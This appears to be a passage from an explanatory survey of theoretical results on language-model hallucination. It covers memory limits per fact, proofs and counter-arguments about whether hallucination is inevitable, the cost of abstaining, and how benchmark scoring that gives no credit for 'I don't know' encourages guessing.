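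Guo and Li's theorem applies when true claims are very rare. Let P be the distribution of scores on true claims and Q the distribution of scores on false ones. As n grows and n/u shrinks towards zero, the minimum memory per fact approaches the smallest divergence D(P‖Q) among pairs that keep the average errors within given limits. If only one pair achieves this minimum, a model whose memory use approaches the minimum must also have score distributions that approach that pair.

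The lower bound again follows from the data-processing inequality. The model computes all u scores from its memory, so the memory must hold at least as much information about the set of true claims as the scores do. The scores hold at least u times the information that one score gives about the truth of one claim, minus a correction of ½ log2(8n) bits. For n = 1,000 facts, the correction is about 6.5 bits in total. Dividing this lower bound by n and making true claims ever rarer gives D(P‖Q).

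This much memory can also be enough. Suppose a catalogue of score lists is fixed before training, and each list gives a high score to a random share q of all claims and zero to the others. A given list gives all n true claims the high score with probability q^n, so a catalogue of somewhat more than (1/q)^n lists probably contains one that does. The model only has to store the number of that list, which takes about n log2(1/q) bits, or log2(1/q) bits per fact. The list also gives the high score to a share q of the false claims.

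### Why forgetting costs more

The best pattern of scores depends on how we measure errors. Guo and Li use logarithmic loss, which is also a standard penalty for training models to estimate probabilities. A score of x costs −ln x if the claim is true and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. Let the average penalty be at most ε₁ on true claims and at most ε₀ on false ones, and suppose that no single score for all claims would satisfy both limits. Then exactly one pattern of scores needs the least memory:

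- every true claim gets the score x = e^(−ε₁);
- a share q = ε₀ / (−ln(1 − x)) of the false claims gets the same score x;
- all other false claims get zero.

The memory needed is log2(1/q) bits per fact, so each additional bit per fact halves q. For example, limits of 0.105 on true claims and 0.023 on false ones give a score x of 0.9 and a q of 1%, which requires 6.64 bits per fact. If the memory is fixed, q is fixed too, and trading one limit against the other changes only x.

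No false claim gets a middling score, although an unsure person would give one to a doubtful claim. D(P‖Q) depends only on how often false claims get scores that true claims also get, so a false claim saves memory only if it gets the same score as the facts. Any other score above zero adds to the penalty without saving memory. Because these false claims get the same score as the facts, no cut-off on the score can separate the two.

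Suppose there are 1,000 true claims among a billion plausible ones, and a model's memory holds 6,640 bits. An exact list of all 1,000 would take about 21,400 bits, because it has to distinguish each true claim from about a million false ones. A model that stores facts exactly can therefore keep only about 287 and forgets the other 713. It can't distinguish the forgotten facts from the false claims, so it has to give them all the same score. The score that minimizes the average penalty on true claims plus the average penalty on false ones is about 0.42, which gives a total of 1.16. If the model instead recognizes all 1,000 facts but mistakes 1% of the false claims for facts, the best score for everything it accepts is 0.99. The total is then 0.06, about a twentieth of the penalty for forgetting with the same memory.

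The result depends heavily on the penalty. Logarithmic loss severely penalizes a low score on a true claim, and the penalty is infinite if the score is zero. The model with the exact list could reject everything not on the list and so accept no false claims. The other model accepts 1% of a billion false claims, or 10 million, along with its 1,000 true ones. Someone who would rather have 287 reliable facts than 1,000 facts mixed with 10 million errors would choose the list. Guo and Li show that a model trained to give good probability estimates, but short of memory, can lower its loss by being confidently wrong about some claims even though it has seen every fact.

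### Rules and facts in one budget

The calculation for related facts above gives the model its rules free of charge. Xu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts*, count the memory that rules take up. In their setting, there are atomic facts, which no rule can predict, and composite facts, which follow from atomic ones. For example, if Anna's father is Josef and Josef's mother is Clara, then Clara is Anna's grandmother. The training data are a random selection of the true facts of both kinds. The information that the model holds about its training data then splits exactly into three amounts:

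I(model; data) = I(model; rules) + I(model; atomic facts | rules) + I(model; selection | all facts).

The vertical bar means "given", so the middle amount is the information the model stores about the atomic facts beyond what the rules reveal. The last amount is the information it stores about which true facts happened to be in the training data. For example, the model might store whether the data stated that Clara is Anna's grandmother or left it to be inferred. Xu and colleagues call this excess memorization because it takes up memory without adding information about the world.

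If the total is at most C bits, whatever goes to rules and to the selection is missing for the n atomic facts. For a model that accepts every true atomic claim, with true claims rare among the candidates, the share q of false atomic claims that it also accepts must satisfy

C_rule + C_gen + n log2(1/q) ≤ C.

C_rule is the least information needed to identify the right set of rules with a given probability of error. Its formula is the K-answer formula with sets of rules in place of answers. C_gen is a minimum for excess memorization. Xu and colleagues calculate this minimum from the gap between the model's average losses on training examples and on unseen ones.

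Suppose the memory budget is 10,000 bits and there are 1,000 atomic facts. If all the memory goes to the facts, they get 10 bits each, and q can be as low as 0.1%. If the rules take 4,000 bits, the facts get 6 bits each, and q is at least 1.6%. If another 2,000 bits go to excess memorization, the facts get 4 bits each, and q is at least 6.3%. Rules can still be a good use of memory. If they let the model derive 5,000 composite facts, they save the 30,000 bits needed to store those facts separately at 6 bits each. Learning rules can therefore make a model more accurate overall and still increase its errors on facts that follow from no rule, such as dates of birth.

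The memory actually wasted could be far more than the term C_gen, and the bound wouldn't reflect the difference. With 5,000 composite facts in training, 5,000 held out, and a gap of 0.1 on a loss scale from 0 to 1, C_gen is only 36 bits.

Guo and Li argue that training uses the memory budget for rules and other regularities first, because common patterns reduce the training loss more than rare facts do. They add that the usual techniques against overfitting discourage pure memorization. If they are right, only the leftover memory is available for unpredictable facts, and it may be tiny compared with the size of the model. A larger model should still have more of it. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theory about language models, cites a finding by Lu and colleagues that the capacity for facts grows linearly with model size. If the number of facts stayed the same, doubling this capacity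 would double the bits per fact. That would square q, reducing a q of 1% to 0.01%.

Xu and colleagues also analyze a simple learner to see whether a better mix of training data removes the conflict. Each fact is a number. Atomic facts scatter around zero, and composite facts scatter around some other value θ. The learner fits one bell curve of fixed width to all of them and accepts any number close enough to its center. A larger share of composite facts in the training data moves the center towards θ, which improves recall of composite facts and worsens recall of atomic ones. To accept 90% of both kinds, the learner has to accept a wide range of numbers, including many that match no fact. With standard deviations of 0.3 for atomic and 0.5 for composite facts, it then accepts at least 69% of the false candidates it generates if θ is 1, and at least 87% if θ is 2, whatever the mix of training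 data. But this learner has only one adjustable number, so the result is weak evidence about models with billions of them.

### How well the assumptions fit real facts

All three papers rely on facts that are at least partly random, and real facts are often easier to guess. If half of all botanists studied under the same professor and the other half were spread evenly over the remaining nine, the entropy would be 2.58 bits per botanist instead of 3.32, and a model with no memory of our botanist would be right half the time by naming that professor. The floors fit birthdays, phone numbers and catalogue numbers best, and they can be far too high for facts with more of a pattern.

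Wang and colleagues' bound also depends on every question being equally likely. Suppose that a model with 160 bits has seen 500 facts with ten possible answers each, and 90% of questions are about 48 of them. If the model stores those 48 exactly and guesses the other 452, it gets 90% of questions about the 452 wrong, but only 9% of all questions. The floor for equally likely questions is 65%. People do ask about some facts much more than others, so users' actual error rate can be well below that floor.

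In Guo and Li's setting, the corresponding difficulty is that q is the share of all false claims that the model accepts, but a model writing text evaluates only a few of them. With a q of 1%, about 1% of the claims it accepts are false if it evaluates one false claim for every true one, and about half are false if it evaluates 99 for every true one. The theorem doesn't determine which ratio is more realistic, so we can't convert q into factual precision without knowing how the model generates its candidate claims.

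A model that can use a search engine avoids these limits, but it has to find the right document and read it correctly. Wang and colleagues suggest that a similar limit applies to facts in a long prompt, which may compete for the model's attention. They apply the same formula to that case, but only as an analogy, since nobody has shown that attention has a fixed capacity in bits.

B is hard to measure in practice, because it can be much smaller than the number of bits in the model's parameters. Without a separate estimate of B, almost any error rate on seen facts would be compatible with the theory, because a high rate could always result from a small B or a wasteful code. The theorems are easiest to test when researchers choose the facts and control how many a model has to store.

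### Where answer length comes in

None of the formulas in this section includes answer length. In Wang and colleagues' paper, each answer is one choice among K, the other two papers concern judgments about one claim at a time, and Xu and colleagues leave open-ended writing to future work. Length matters indirectly, because a longer biography uses more of the facts the model has stored about the botanist, and its precision therefore depends on how the model has divided its memory among those facts.

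Suppose the model has 160 bits of memory for 500 ten-way facts about her, and each claim in the biography states one of them. If it spreads this memory evenly and optimally, the expected precision is about 35% at any length. If it instead stores 48 facts exactly and states those first, an 11-claim biography is entirely true. Expected precision falls to 49% at 110 claims, because the model guesses 62 of them, and to 19% at 500 claims. Storing 48 facts exactly therefore gives higher expected precision than spreading the memory only up to about 175 claims.

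## Proofs that hallucination is inevitable, and what they assume

A model with unlimited memory could store every fact in its training data, so the floors in the previous section would not apply to it. Several papers argue that such a model would still hallucinate. They define hallucination in different ways, and only some give a minimum rate.

### Facts that the training data state only once

Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, study models straight after pretraining, the first stage of training, when a model learns only to predict text. They assume that each document contains at most one "factoid", an arbitrary piece of information such as what somebody had for lunch on a given day, and that every factoid in the training data is true. They also assume that, among factoids missing from the data, false ones vastly outnumber true ones and nothing in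 the data shows which are which. The model writes documents without a prompt, and it hallucinates when it writes a false factoid.

The bound is useful only for models that are close to calibrated. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 30% of the days for which she forecasts a 30% chance of rain. Similarly, a language model is calibrated if the factoids that it writes with a given probability turn up in real text with the same probability on average. For any method of training on n documents, with a probability of at least 99%,

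hallucination rate ≥ m − miscalibration − 300 F/H − 7/√n.

Here m is the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by n. F and H are the numbers of true and false factoids, and miscalibration measures how far the model is from being calibrated, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The denominator of m is the total number of mentions. Suppose the data mention Einstein's birthday six times, Marie Curie's twice, and those of two obscure botanists once each. Two of the ten mentions are of birthdays that appear only once, so m is 20%, even though half of the four people appear only once.

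Facts that appear only once in the training data indicate how much the data have missed. If we remove one mention at random, the chance that no other mention of the same fact remains is m. So m approximates the chance that the next mention in fresh text will concern a fact missing from the training data, and is called the Good-Turing estimate of that chance. A calibrated model gives unseen factoids about as much total probability as real text does, which is roughly m. The model cannot separate the few true ones from the many false ones, so nearly all of this probability goes to false ones.

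A model could therefore memorize every fact that appears once in its training data and still hallucinate others. Kalai and Vempala construct such a model to show that the floor cannot be much higher in general. It repeats a fact from its training data with probability 1 − m, and otherwise picks an unseen factoid at random. It is almost perfectly calibrated and hallucinates at a rate of at most m.

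The correction terms determine which facts the bound covers. With a million documents, the last term is only 0.7 percentage points. But each birthday has 364 false alternatives, so the 300 F/H term is 82 percentage points, which leaves almost nothing of the floor. The bound is useful for facts with an enormous number of false alternatives, such as who ate what, where and when. It also weakens when facts are predictable, as when people eat the same lunch every day. If some unseen factoids are up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, the 300 F/H term grows by a factor of r.

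Published books and articles usually appear many times in the training data, on web pages, in CVs and in other papers' references, so their m should be low. Yet models have often invented references. Kalai and Vempala suggest limited model capacity as one cause. If so, these errors are an example of the memory limits described in the previous section.

### Writing true statements is harder than recognizing them

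A second bound, which OpenAI published in 2025, covers prompts and "I don't know" answers, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They split all plausible responses into a set V of valid ones and a set E of errors, and compare two tasks. One is to generate a response. The other is to classify a given response as valid or not, in a test where half the items are valid responses from the training distribution and half are errors picked at random. Any language model can take this test if we count a response as accepted when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Without prompts, the bound is

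generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V|/|E| − δ.

The term δ, a weak measure of miscalibration, is the gap between the total probability the model assigns to the responses it accepts and their total probability in the training distribution.

Suppose real text states the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often, and a model has learned 800 of them and never seen the other 200. It writes each known birthday with probability 1/1,000. For each of the other people, it spreads that probability evenly over 365 dates, giving each date 1/365,000. There are 364,000 possible errors, so the model accepts statements with a probability above 1/364,000, which are the 800 known birthdays, and rejects everything else. It wrongly rejects 20% of the valid items, which make up half the test, so its classification error is 10%. The accepted birthdays have a total probability of 80% in both real text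 and the model's output, so δ is zero. |V|/|E| is 0.3%, so the bound implies that at least 19.7% of the statements the model writes must be false, and the actual share is 19.9%.

The factor of two arises in the proof because false statements make up half the test. Each false statement above the threshold therefore adds 1/(2|E|) to the classification error but at least 1/|E| to the generation error. Below the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the valid statements it rejects. A model with a small δ puts about as much probability below the threshold as the training distribution does. Each valid statement there gets at most 1/|E| from the model, so together they get at most |V|/|E|, and false statements get the rest.

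The result also covers errors with causes other than missing facts, because a classifier can fail when its form doesn't suit the task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old kind of language model that predicts each word from the two before it. The model should complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind", and the same sentence beginning with "He" with "his mind". In both cases it can use only the words "out of", so it is wrong at least half the time, however much text it was trained on.

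### What the birthday bound amounts to

For arbitrary facts, the comparison with classification leads to a sharper version of the first bound. With N training examples and a probability of at least 99%,

error ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ.

Here s is the number of questions that the training data answer exactly once, divided by N, and |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is 0.5 percentage points, compared with 82 points for the corresponding term in the older bound. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated model comes close to this floor. If s is 20%, the numbers are:

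| Training examples | Floor for a calibrated model | Error that some calibrated model can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | none | 32.9% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 21.2% |
| 100 million | 18.0% | 20.1% |
| 10 billion | 19.3% | 20.0% |

The bound holds however many "I don't know" answers the training data contains. A calibrated model matches how often people in its training data decline to answer, but it doesn't learn to decline exactly when the model itself lacks the fact.

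A model that does decline in those cases can avoid every error, but doing so increases δ. Suppose that 20% of the probability in the training distribution belongs to birthdays the model has never seen. If the model always answers "I don't know" about these people, all of its responses are above the threshold. Responses above the threshold then have a total probability of 100% under the model but only 80% in the training distribution, so δ is 20 points and the floor falls to zero.

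Whether the bound applies to a given model therefore depends on whether δ is small. Pretraining tends to keep it small, because a model with nonzero δ could lower its training loss by scaling the probabilities of all accepted responses up or down together. GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards good answers. Kalai and colleagues conclude that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models, meaning models fresh from pretraining. Their counterexample is a program with a database of questions and answers and a calculator, which replies "I don't know" to everything else. This bound is not enough to explain guessing by deployed models, which they attribute to scoring rules that reward it.

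### A truth chosen to contradict every model

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) represents the truth as a function that assigns one correct output to every possible input. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, its output is wrong for at least one input. The paper proves that for every model a computer can run, there is a truth about which it hallucinates. Neither the definition nor the proof uses probabilities.

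The proof uses diagonalization, a method that the mathematician Georg Cantor invented to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. We list all models in some order, counting each stage of training as a separate model, and list all questions too. Then we choose the true answer to the first question so that the first model is wrong, the true answer to the second question so that the second model is wrong, and so on. With three models and yes-or-no questions, it looks like this:

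| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **yes** | no | yes |
| Model 2 | yes | **yes** | no |
| Model 3 | no | no | **no** |
| Truth | no | no | yes |

Each model in the numbered list gets the question with its own number wrong. To make each model wrong infinitely often, Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli choose a true answer to question i that differs from the answers of all models up to number i. The number of possible answers must therefore grow with i, so this construction would fail under a length cap. The result still holds under a cap because we can instead repeat every model infinitely often in the list, and then "yes" and "no" are enough. One of their theorems also concerns yes-or-no questions, about which of two items comes first in an ordering.

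Answer length does matter in one of their examples, which asks a model to list every string of n characters from a two-character alphabet. For n = 20, the list has over a million entries and about 21 million characters. A model that runs out of time or space counts as hallucinating under their definition because its list is incomplete. But if every string it wrote belongs on the list, its only errors are omissions.

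The theorem's main weakness is that its proof defines the truth according to the models, so that for any given model there is a possible world in which the model is wrong. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli conclude that hallucination "cannot be eliminated in the real world". That doesn't follow, because the botanist's birth year was fixed before language models existed. The theorem does rule out a model that could learn every computable truth from examples. It also shows that there are well-defined problems no computer program can solve, but a model could decline to answer those.

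Their treatment of abstention is not entirely consistent. Since each input has one correct output, "I don't know" normally counts as wrong. But in the discussion they allow a model to decline any number of questions, and say that a model that never answers never hallucinates. Once a model answers a question outside its training data, that answer is wrong under some conceivable version of the truth. They also accept that the theorem does not apply to models that get information about the truth from another source, such as a database.

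### Infinitely many errors that almost never happen

Even if a model is wrong about infinitely many questions, users might hardly ever ask one of them. Suppose people ask question number i with probability 1/2^i. If the model is right about the first 10 questions and wrong about all the rest, the chance of an error is only 1 in 1,024.

Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, turn this observation into a theorem. They allow several acceptable outputs for each input and measure the probability that the model's output is not among them. They strengthen the negative result by proving that there is a single truth about which every computable model is wrong infinitely often. They also prove that some training method can bring the probability of hallucination arbitrarily close to zero, for any truth and any distribution of questions,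 given enough correct training data.

The program memorizes every question in its training data with its answer, and returns an empty text for any other question. Very long questions are rare, and there are only finitely many shorter ones, so a large enough training set will contain nearly every question that users are likely to ask.

Suppose that questions use an alphabet of 27 characters and that 99% of them have at most ten characters. By the theorem, about 2 × 10^19 training examples are then enough to keep the probability of hallucination below 3%, with 97% confidence. Suzuki and colleagues show that without further assumptions about language, no method can manage with much less data in the worst case. They use rote memorization only to show that the diagonal argument can't explain the errors of real models. Their formula depends on the length of the questions but not of the answers.

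They also count the empty text as a hallucination unless it is acceptable. If we count it as an abstention instead, the memorizing program never hallucinates, even with a single training example, because all its non-empty outputs come from correct data.

This result is compatible with the bounds for calibrated models because the two assume different amounts of data. Kalai and Vempala draw their training documents from the real-world distribution, although Suzuki and colleagues set their paper aside as one about training data that differ from the real world. Kalai and Vempala give a floor for a fixed number of documents. As that number grows and the distribution stays the same, the share of unseen facts shrinks towards zero, and the floor shrinks with it.

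### A world that keeps changing

Bowen Xu (2025), in *Hallucination is Inevitable for LLMs with the Open World Assumption*, objects to both sides of this exchange. Against the diagonal argument, he argues that real inputs and outputs have limited length, so their number is finite and a model could in theory memorize them all. This is correct, although a vocabulary of 50,000 words allows about 10^470 possible 100-word inputs. Against Suzuki and colleagues, he argues that nobody can guarantee that future questions will resemble the training data.

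He separates false memorization, where a model contradicts its training data, from false generalization, where it wrongly extends a pattern to a new case. False memorization can be corrected, since the right answer is already in the data. He considers false generalization inevitable for any system facing an open-ended future, and borrows Bertrand Russell's example of a turkey that is fed every morning and expects to be fed again on the day it is slaughtered. A second model that checks the first would have the same problem, because it also has to generalize.

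This is a philosophical argument about induction and gives no hallucination rate. It shows that past success doesn't guarantee future success, which is weaker than showing that errors must occur. Bowen Xu agrees that a model could avoid many errors by saying "I don't know", but he rejects this as a general solution because a model that had learned "x\*2=x+x" should be able to work out 1\*2 without having seen the answer. His argument therefore shows that a model that goes beyond its data can't be guaranteed free of errors.

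### Four properties that conflict

In *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, Karpowicz (2025) treats a model's internal components as bidders in an auction, each with partial knowledge and each competing to influence the answer. Ideally, the components would report their knowledge truthfully, every relevant component would take part, the combined answer would be no more confident than their knowledge justifies, and it would be the best answer that knowledge allows. His theorem, which builds on the Green-Laffont theorem from the economics of auctions, is that these four properties cannot all hold when the components compete over a fact they all have information about.

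A second version of the argument applies Jensen's inequality to components that give probabilities. Suppose two components give the word that actually comes next probabilities of 90% and 30%. Their logarithmic losses are 0.15 and 1.74 bits, an average of 0.94. If the model averages the two probabilities, it gives the word 60%, and its loss is 0.74 bits, which is 0.21 bits lower than the components' average loss. There is a gap like this whenever the components give the actual next word different probabilities.

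Karpowicz defines hallucination as this kind of excess confidence and says that the answer may still be true. He also says that the theorem does not prove that every model or every query must fail. In his example, a user asks about the outcome of trade talks, and the model has information that the talks took place but not about how they ended. It can give an answer limited to that information. Karpowicz objects that users may find this less satisfying than an invented agreement, but the answer contains no false claim. His theorem therefore gives no floor on hallucination as defined here, and it does not involve answer length.

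### Saying everything true and nothing false

Another line of work, language generation in the limit, studies programs that see an endless stream of valid texts from an unknown language and must learn to produce new valid texts. A program succeeds if it makes no errors after some finite time. "Language" here means any set of valid texts, so it could be the set of all true statements about a topic.

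Suppose the botanist kept an endless catalogue of numbered specimens. She used every odd number, and she used the even numbers either up to some unknown point or without end. A program given entries from the catalogue can avoid errors by naming only new odd numbers, but it then leaves out all the even ones. If the even numbers stop, a program that keeps naming higher ones will be wrong forever. If they never stop, a program that eventually treats the highest one so far as the last can be led by an unlucky order of entries to repeat that mistake again and again. No program is guaranteed to eventually cover the whole catalogue and nothing else.

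OpenAI cites proofs by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) that, for broad classes of languages, a model that generalizes beyond its training data must either produce invalid texts or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model can therefore avoid false claims by leaving out some valid texts, so this trade-off sets no floor on false claims alone. The trade-off holds whatever the length of the individual texts.

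Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, study programs that may go on making errors forever. A program that errs at steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on makes infinitely many errors, but they make up 10% of the first 100 steps and only 0.1% of the first million. They prove that allowing infinitely many errors, even if the share of steps with errors shrinks to zero, lets programs handle some collections of languages that they otherwise could not. These results show what a program gains when it may err more often, and do not estimate error rates for real models.

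### Which results bound a rate

Only the first two results in this table give a positive minimum error rate that one could calculate for a particular model and training set:

| Result | What counts as a hallucination | What it proves | How a model can avoid false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kalai and Vempala | A false factoid | A minimum rate for calibrated models | Give up calibration |
| Kalai and colleagues | Any response in the error set | A minimum rate for calibrated models | Give up calibration, for example by abstaining |
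| Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli | Any output except the single correct one | Errors exist for some imaginable truth | Decline every question outside the training data |
| Suzuki and colleagues | Any unacceptable output | Errors exist, but their probability can approach zero | Use more data, or abstain |
| Bowen Xu | False memorization or false generalization | Nothing guarantees correct answers to new questions | Give up generalizing |
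| Karpowicz | Excess confidence | Four desirable properties conflict | The theorem doesn't require any |
| Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas | An invalid text | Validity conflicts with full breadth | Leave out some valid texts |

### How the unit of scoring brings length in

None of these floors includes answer length as a variable. Kalai and Vempala allow only one factoid per document and concede that documents with several facts might make models hallucinate less. OpenAI's framework counts a longer text, such as a biography, as an error if it contains one or more falsehoods, so length affects the floor through the definition of an error. OpenAI also notes that it would be natural to consider degrees of hallucination.

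Suppose a calibrated base model has to state a fixed set of facts about each person, and 20% of those facts are missing from its training data. It guesses the missing facts and is nearly always wrong, so about 20% of its claims are false at any length. The share of responses with at least one error again depends on how the errors cluster. That share is about 20% at any length if the missing facts all concern the same people, but 67% for five claims and 91% for 11 if each fact is missing independently.

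Counting whole responses also changes the correction term |V|/|E|. A single true-or-false question has one right answer and one wrong one, so the term is 100% and the bound gives no positive floor. If a response has to answer ten such questions in order, there is one fully correct response and 1,023 incorrect ones, so the term falls to 0.1%. The bound can then give a positive floor, but only because we grouped the same questions into one response.

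The once-only count should be applied to individual facts rather than whole documents. Almost every long biography in the training data is unique, so counting documents would put m close to 100%, and a calibrated model would seem certain to get nearly every biography wrong. But the proof assumes that almost everything the model hasn't seen is false and that the model can't tell which exceptions are true. A new biography can combine facts that the model has seen many times, and then every claim in it is true. We can work out how many responses contain an error only after counting fact by fact.

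If a model doesn't choose which facts to state, a length cap can lower the floor on the share of responses that contain errors, and a required length can raise it. In both cases, the floor on the share of claims that are false stays at about 20%.

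## Whether declining to answer escapes the trade-off

A program that replies "I don't know" to every question never hallucinates. It needs no memory, and its reply fits under almost any length cap. It fails only when an answer of a certain length is required, because "I don't know" makes no claim about the botanist. A theorem can therefore set a positive floor on false statements only if it restricts how often a model may decline.

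In a 2025 talk, Santosh Vempala, who co-wrote the OpenAI paper on why models hallucinate, raised the objection that a model could escape the classification bound by always declining to answer. The bound's calibration term accounts for this case, since such a model is badly miscalibrated. Vempala added that training after pretraining could in principle eliminate hallucination. OpenAI lists the claim that hallucinations are inevitable as a common misconception, because models can abstain when they are uncertain.

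But a model that always declines is useless. A more practical question is how many true answers a model must give up to avoid false ones, and how much memory it needs to decline the right questions.

### Storing which facts the model knows

The earlier model has 160 bits of memory for 5,000 questions with ten possible answers each, so it can store 48 answers exactly. If it can also identify which 48 questions they belong to, it can answer those, decline the other 4,952, and make no errors.

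Wang and colleagues count only the memory the model uses for answers, not the memory it would need to record which questions it has answers to. Recording which M of N questions have answers takes about log2 C(N, M) additional bits, where C(N, M) is the number of ways to choose M questions out of N. For 48 out of 5,000, this is 387 bits, more than twice what the answers take up. If 160 bits have to cover both the answers and this record, the model can store only 12 facts.

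A model needs addresses only if it must determine when to decline. If it must answer every question, it can use a list of random answer sheets, as in the first section, with each sheet covering all 5,000 questions. It then stores the number of the sheet that best matches the facts it was given, without recording which questions those facts answer.

The memory needed to decide when to decline depends on how scattered the stored facts are. If the model has been shown all 5,000 answers, it can keep the first 48 on the list and decline the rest, a rule that takes almost no memory. OpenAI gives the example of a small model that has no knowledge of Māori and can decline every question in that language, while a model with some knowledge of Māori has to estimate its confidence each time. By the same reasoning, a model with no facts about the botanist needs little memory to decline questions about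 her, but one that stores thirty assorted facts about her has to keep track of which thirty.

Wang and colleagues also give a formula for a model that answers only A of the N questions. If it stores L facts among those A, its error on the questions it answers is

(L/A) δ(B/L) + (1 − L/A)(1 − 1/K),

where δ(r) is again the lowest error that r bits per fact allow. For 160 bits, with all 5,000 facts seen and no charge for addresses, the best results are:

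| Questions answered | Lowest error among them | Right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 48 | 0 |
| 100 | 28% | 72 | 28 |
| 250 | 53% | 117 | 133 |
| 500 | 65% | 173 | 327 |
| 5,000 | 83% | 845 | 4,155 |

Answering more questions always adds right answers, but wrong answers make up a growing share of those added. Going from 48 questions to 100 adds 24 right answers and 28 wrong ones, while going from 500 to 5,000 adds 672 right answers and 3,828 wrong ones.

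### The memory needed to reject false claims

Questions with ten possible answers are easy in one respect, since the model can be wrong in only nine ways. When the model judges free-standing claims, there can be millions of false ones for each true one. Guo and Li prove a theorem for this case. The model accepts or rejects each claim, and rejecting a claim amounts to declining to assert it. Let a be the recall and b the false-positive rate, with a larger than b. As true claims become ever rarer, the minimum memory per fact approaches the divergence between the two acceptance patterns:

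a log2(a/b) + (1 − a) log2((1 − a)/(1 − b)).

At full recall, this again equals log2(1/b). If b is zero and a is not, the expression is infinite, so a model that accepts any fixed share of the true claims and none of the false ones would need unlimited memory per fact. Guo and Li's result rules out a reverse Bloom filter, one as compact as an ordinary one that sometimes rejects an item it should contain but never accepts a wrong one.

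The memory needed per fact is infinite in the theorem because the number of false claims grows without limit. In a finite universe of claims, the model can keep an exact list. A list of one million facts among 10^13 claims takes about 24.7 bits per fact. Each tenfold increase in the number of false claims adds 3.3 bits per fact, so the memory needed grows slowly but without limit. A false-positive rate of 1% requires 6.6 bits per fact in any very large universe.

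Guo and Li's formula for finite universes also gives the costs in between. At full recall, with the same million facts, they are:

| False-positive rate | False claims accepted | Bits per fact |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 billion | 6.6 |
| 0.001% | 100 million | 16.6 |
| 0.00001% | 1 million | 22.7 |
| 0.0000001% | 10,000 | 24.6 |
| 0 | 0 | 24.7 |

In this example, removing the last 10,000 errors takes less than 0.1 bit of memory per fact. Most of the memory goes to reducing false positives from 100 billion to one million. Guo and Li write that removing the last few errors takes a prohibitive amount of memory, which is true in the limit.

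The theorem applies however the model decides, whether by a calibrated probability, a raw score, or a chain of checks that ends in a single number. As long as these all draw on the same memory, changing the cut-off only moves the model along a frontier, the curve that gives the lowest false-positive rate for each level of recall.

### How much lower recall can buy

Xu and colleagues turn the same trade-off into a direct bound on the false-positive rate. If a model holds R nats per fact (one nat is 1.44 bits) and true claims are rare, then at recall a

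b ≥ exp(−(R + h(a))/a),

where h is the entropy of a two-way choice, also in nats. The bound follows from the divergence above, which in nats equals a ln(1/b) − h(a) + (1 − a) ln(1/(1 − b)). This can't exceed R. Its last term is never negative, so a ln(1/b) − h(a) can't exceed R either, and solving for b gives the bound.

At 4.6 nats, or 6.6 bits, per fact, the bound gives these values for the million facts among 10^13 claims:

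| Recall | Lowest false-positive rate | False claims accepted for each true one |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 100,000 |
| 90% | 0.42% | 47,000 |
| 75% | 0.10% | 14,000 |
| 50% | 0.0025% | 500 |

Giving up half the facts can reduce the false-positive rate by a factor of 400. Most of the reduction comes from having twice as much memory for each remaining fact, which lowers the rate from 1% to 0.01%. The model can also choose to drop the half that fits its code worst, which lowers the rate by another factor of four. In a finite universe, by Guo and Li's formula, the same memory allows a recall of 28% with no false positives.

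A required length limits how much a model can leave out. If the botanist's biography has to include at least 75 of 100 recorded facts, recall can't fall below 75%, and the lowest possible false-positive rate rises from 0.0025% to 0.10%.

These gains also depend on training, because a model that has used its memory for full recall can't obtain them by raising its cut-off afterwards. With the logarithmic loss described earlier, the false claims it accepts score the same as the facts, so any cut-off keeps both or rejects both. If the model declines half of everything at random, its recall falls to 50% and its false-positive rate to 0.5%, about 200 times the lowest possible rate. To reach the frontier at half recall, the model has to be trained from the start to store fewer facts more precisely.

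The theorem by Guo and Li and this bound by Xu and colleagues both assume that the model has seen every true claim and that truth follows no pattern. When truth does follow patterns, a model can reject many false claims without using memory for each one. For example, it can reject a birth date after the botanist's death without storing anything about her.

### When a model should guess

The frontier shows which combinations of recall and error are possible, but the best combination depends on how bad a false answer is. Suppose a right answer earns one point, declining earns zero, and a wrong answer loses L points. If a model's answer has probability p of being right, answering earns p − (1 − p)L points on average. This is positive only if p is greater than t = L/(1 + L), so the model should answer only when its confidence is above t. A test designer who wants models to use a given threshold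 t should set the penalty at L = t/(1 − t).

| Confidence threshold | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

Kalai and colleagues point out that a test can achieve the same effect without negative scores by giving one point for a right answer, t points for declining, and zero for a wrong answer. If t is 0.75, a model should guess only if it is more than 75% sure.

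Ordinary accuracy scoring doesn't penalize wrong answers, so declining never gives the best expected score. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never optimal, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, as long as the score is either 0 or 1, declining scores 0, and at least one possible answer scores 1. Under those conditions, some answer must have a positive chance of being right.

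"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reports that nine of the ten influential benchmarks it examined give no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, uses a ten-point scale. An answer that doesn't help the user may get three or four points, while a fair answer with factual errors gets five or six, so this scale can also score a wrong guess above "I don't know".

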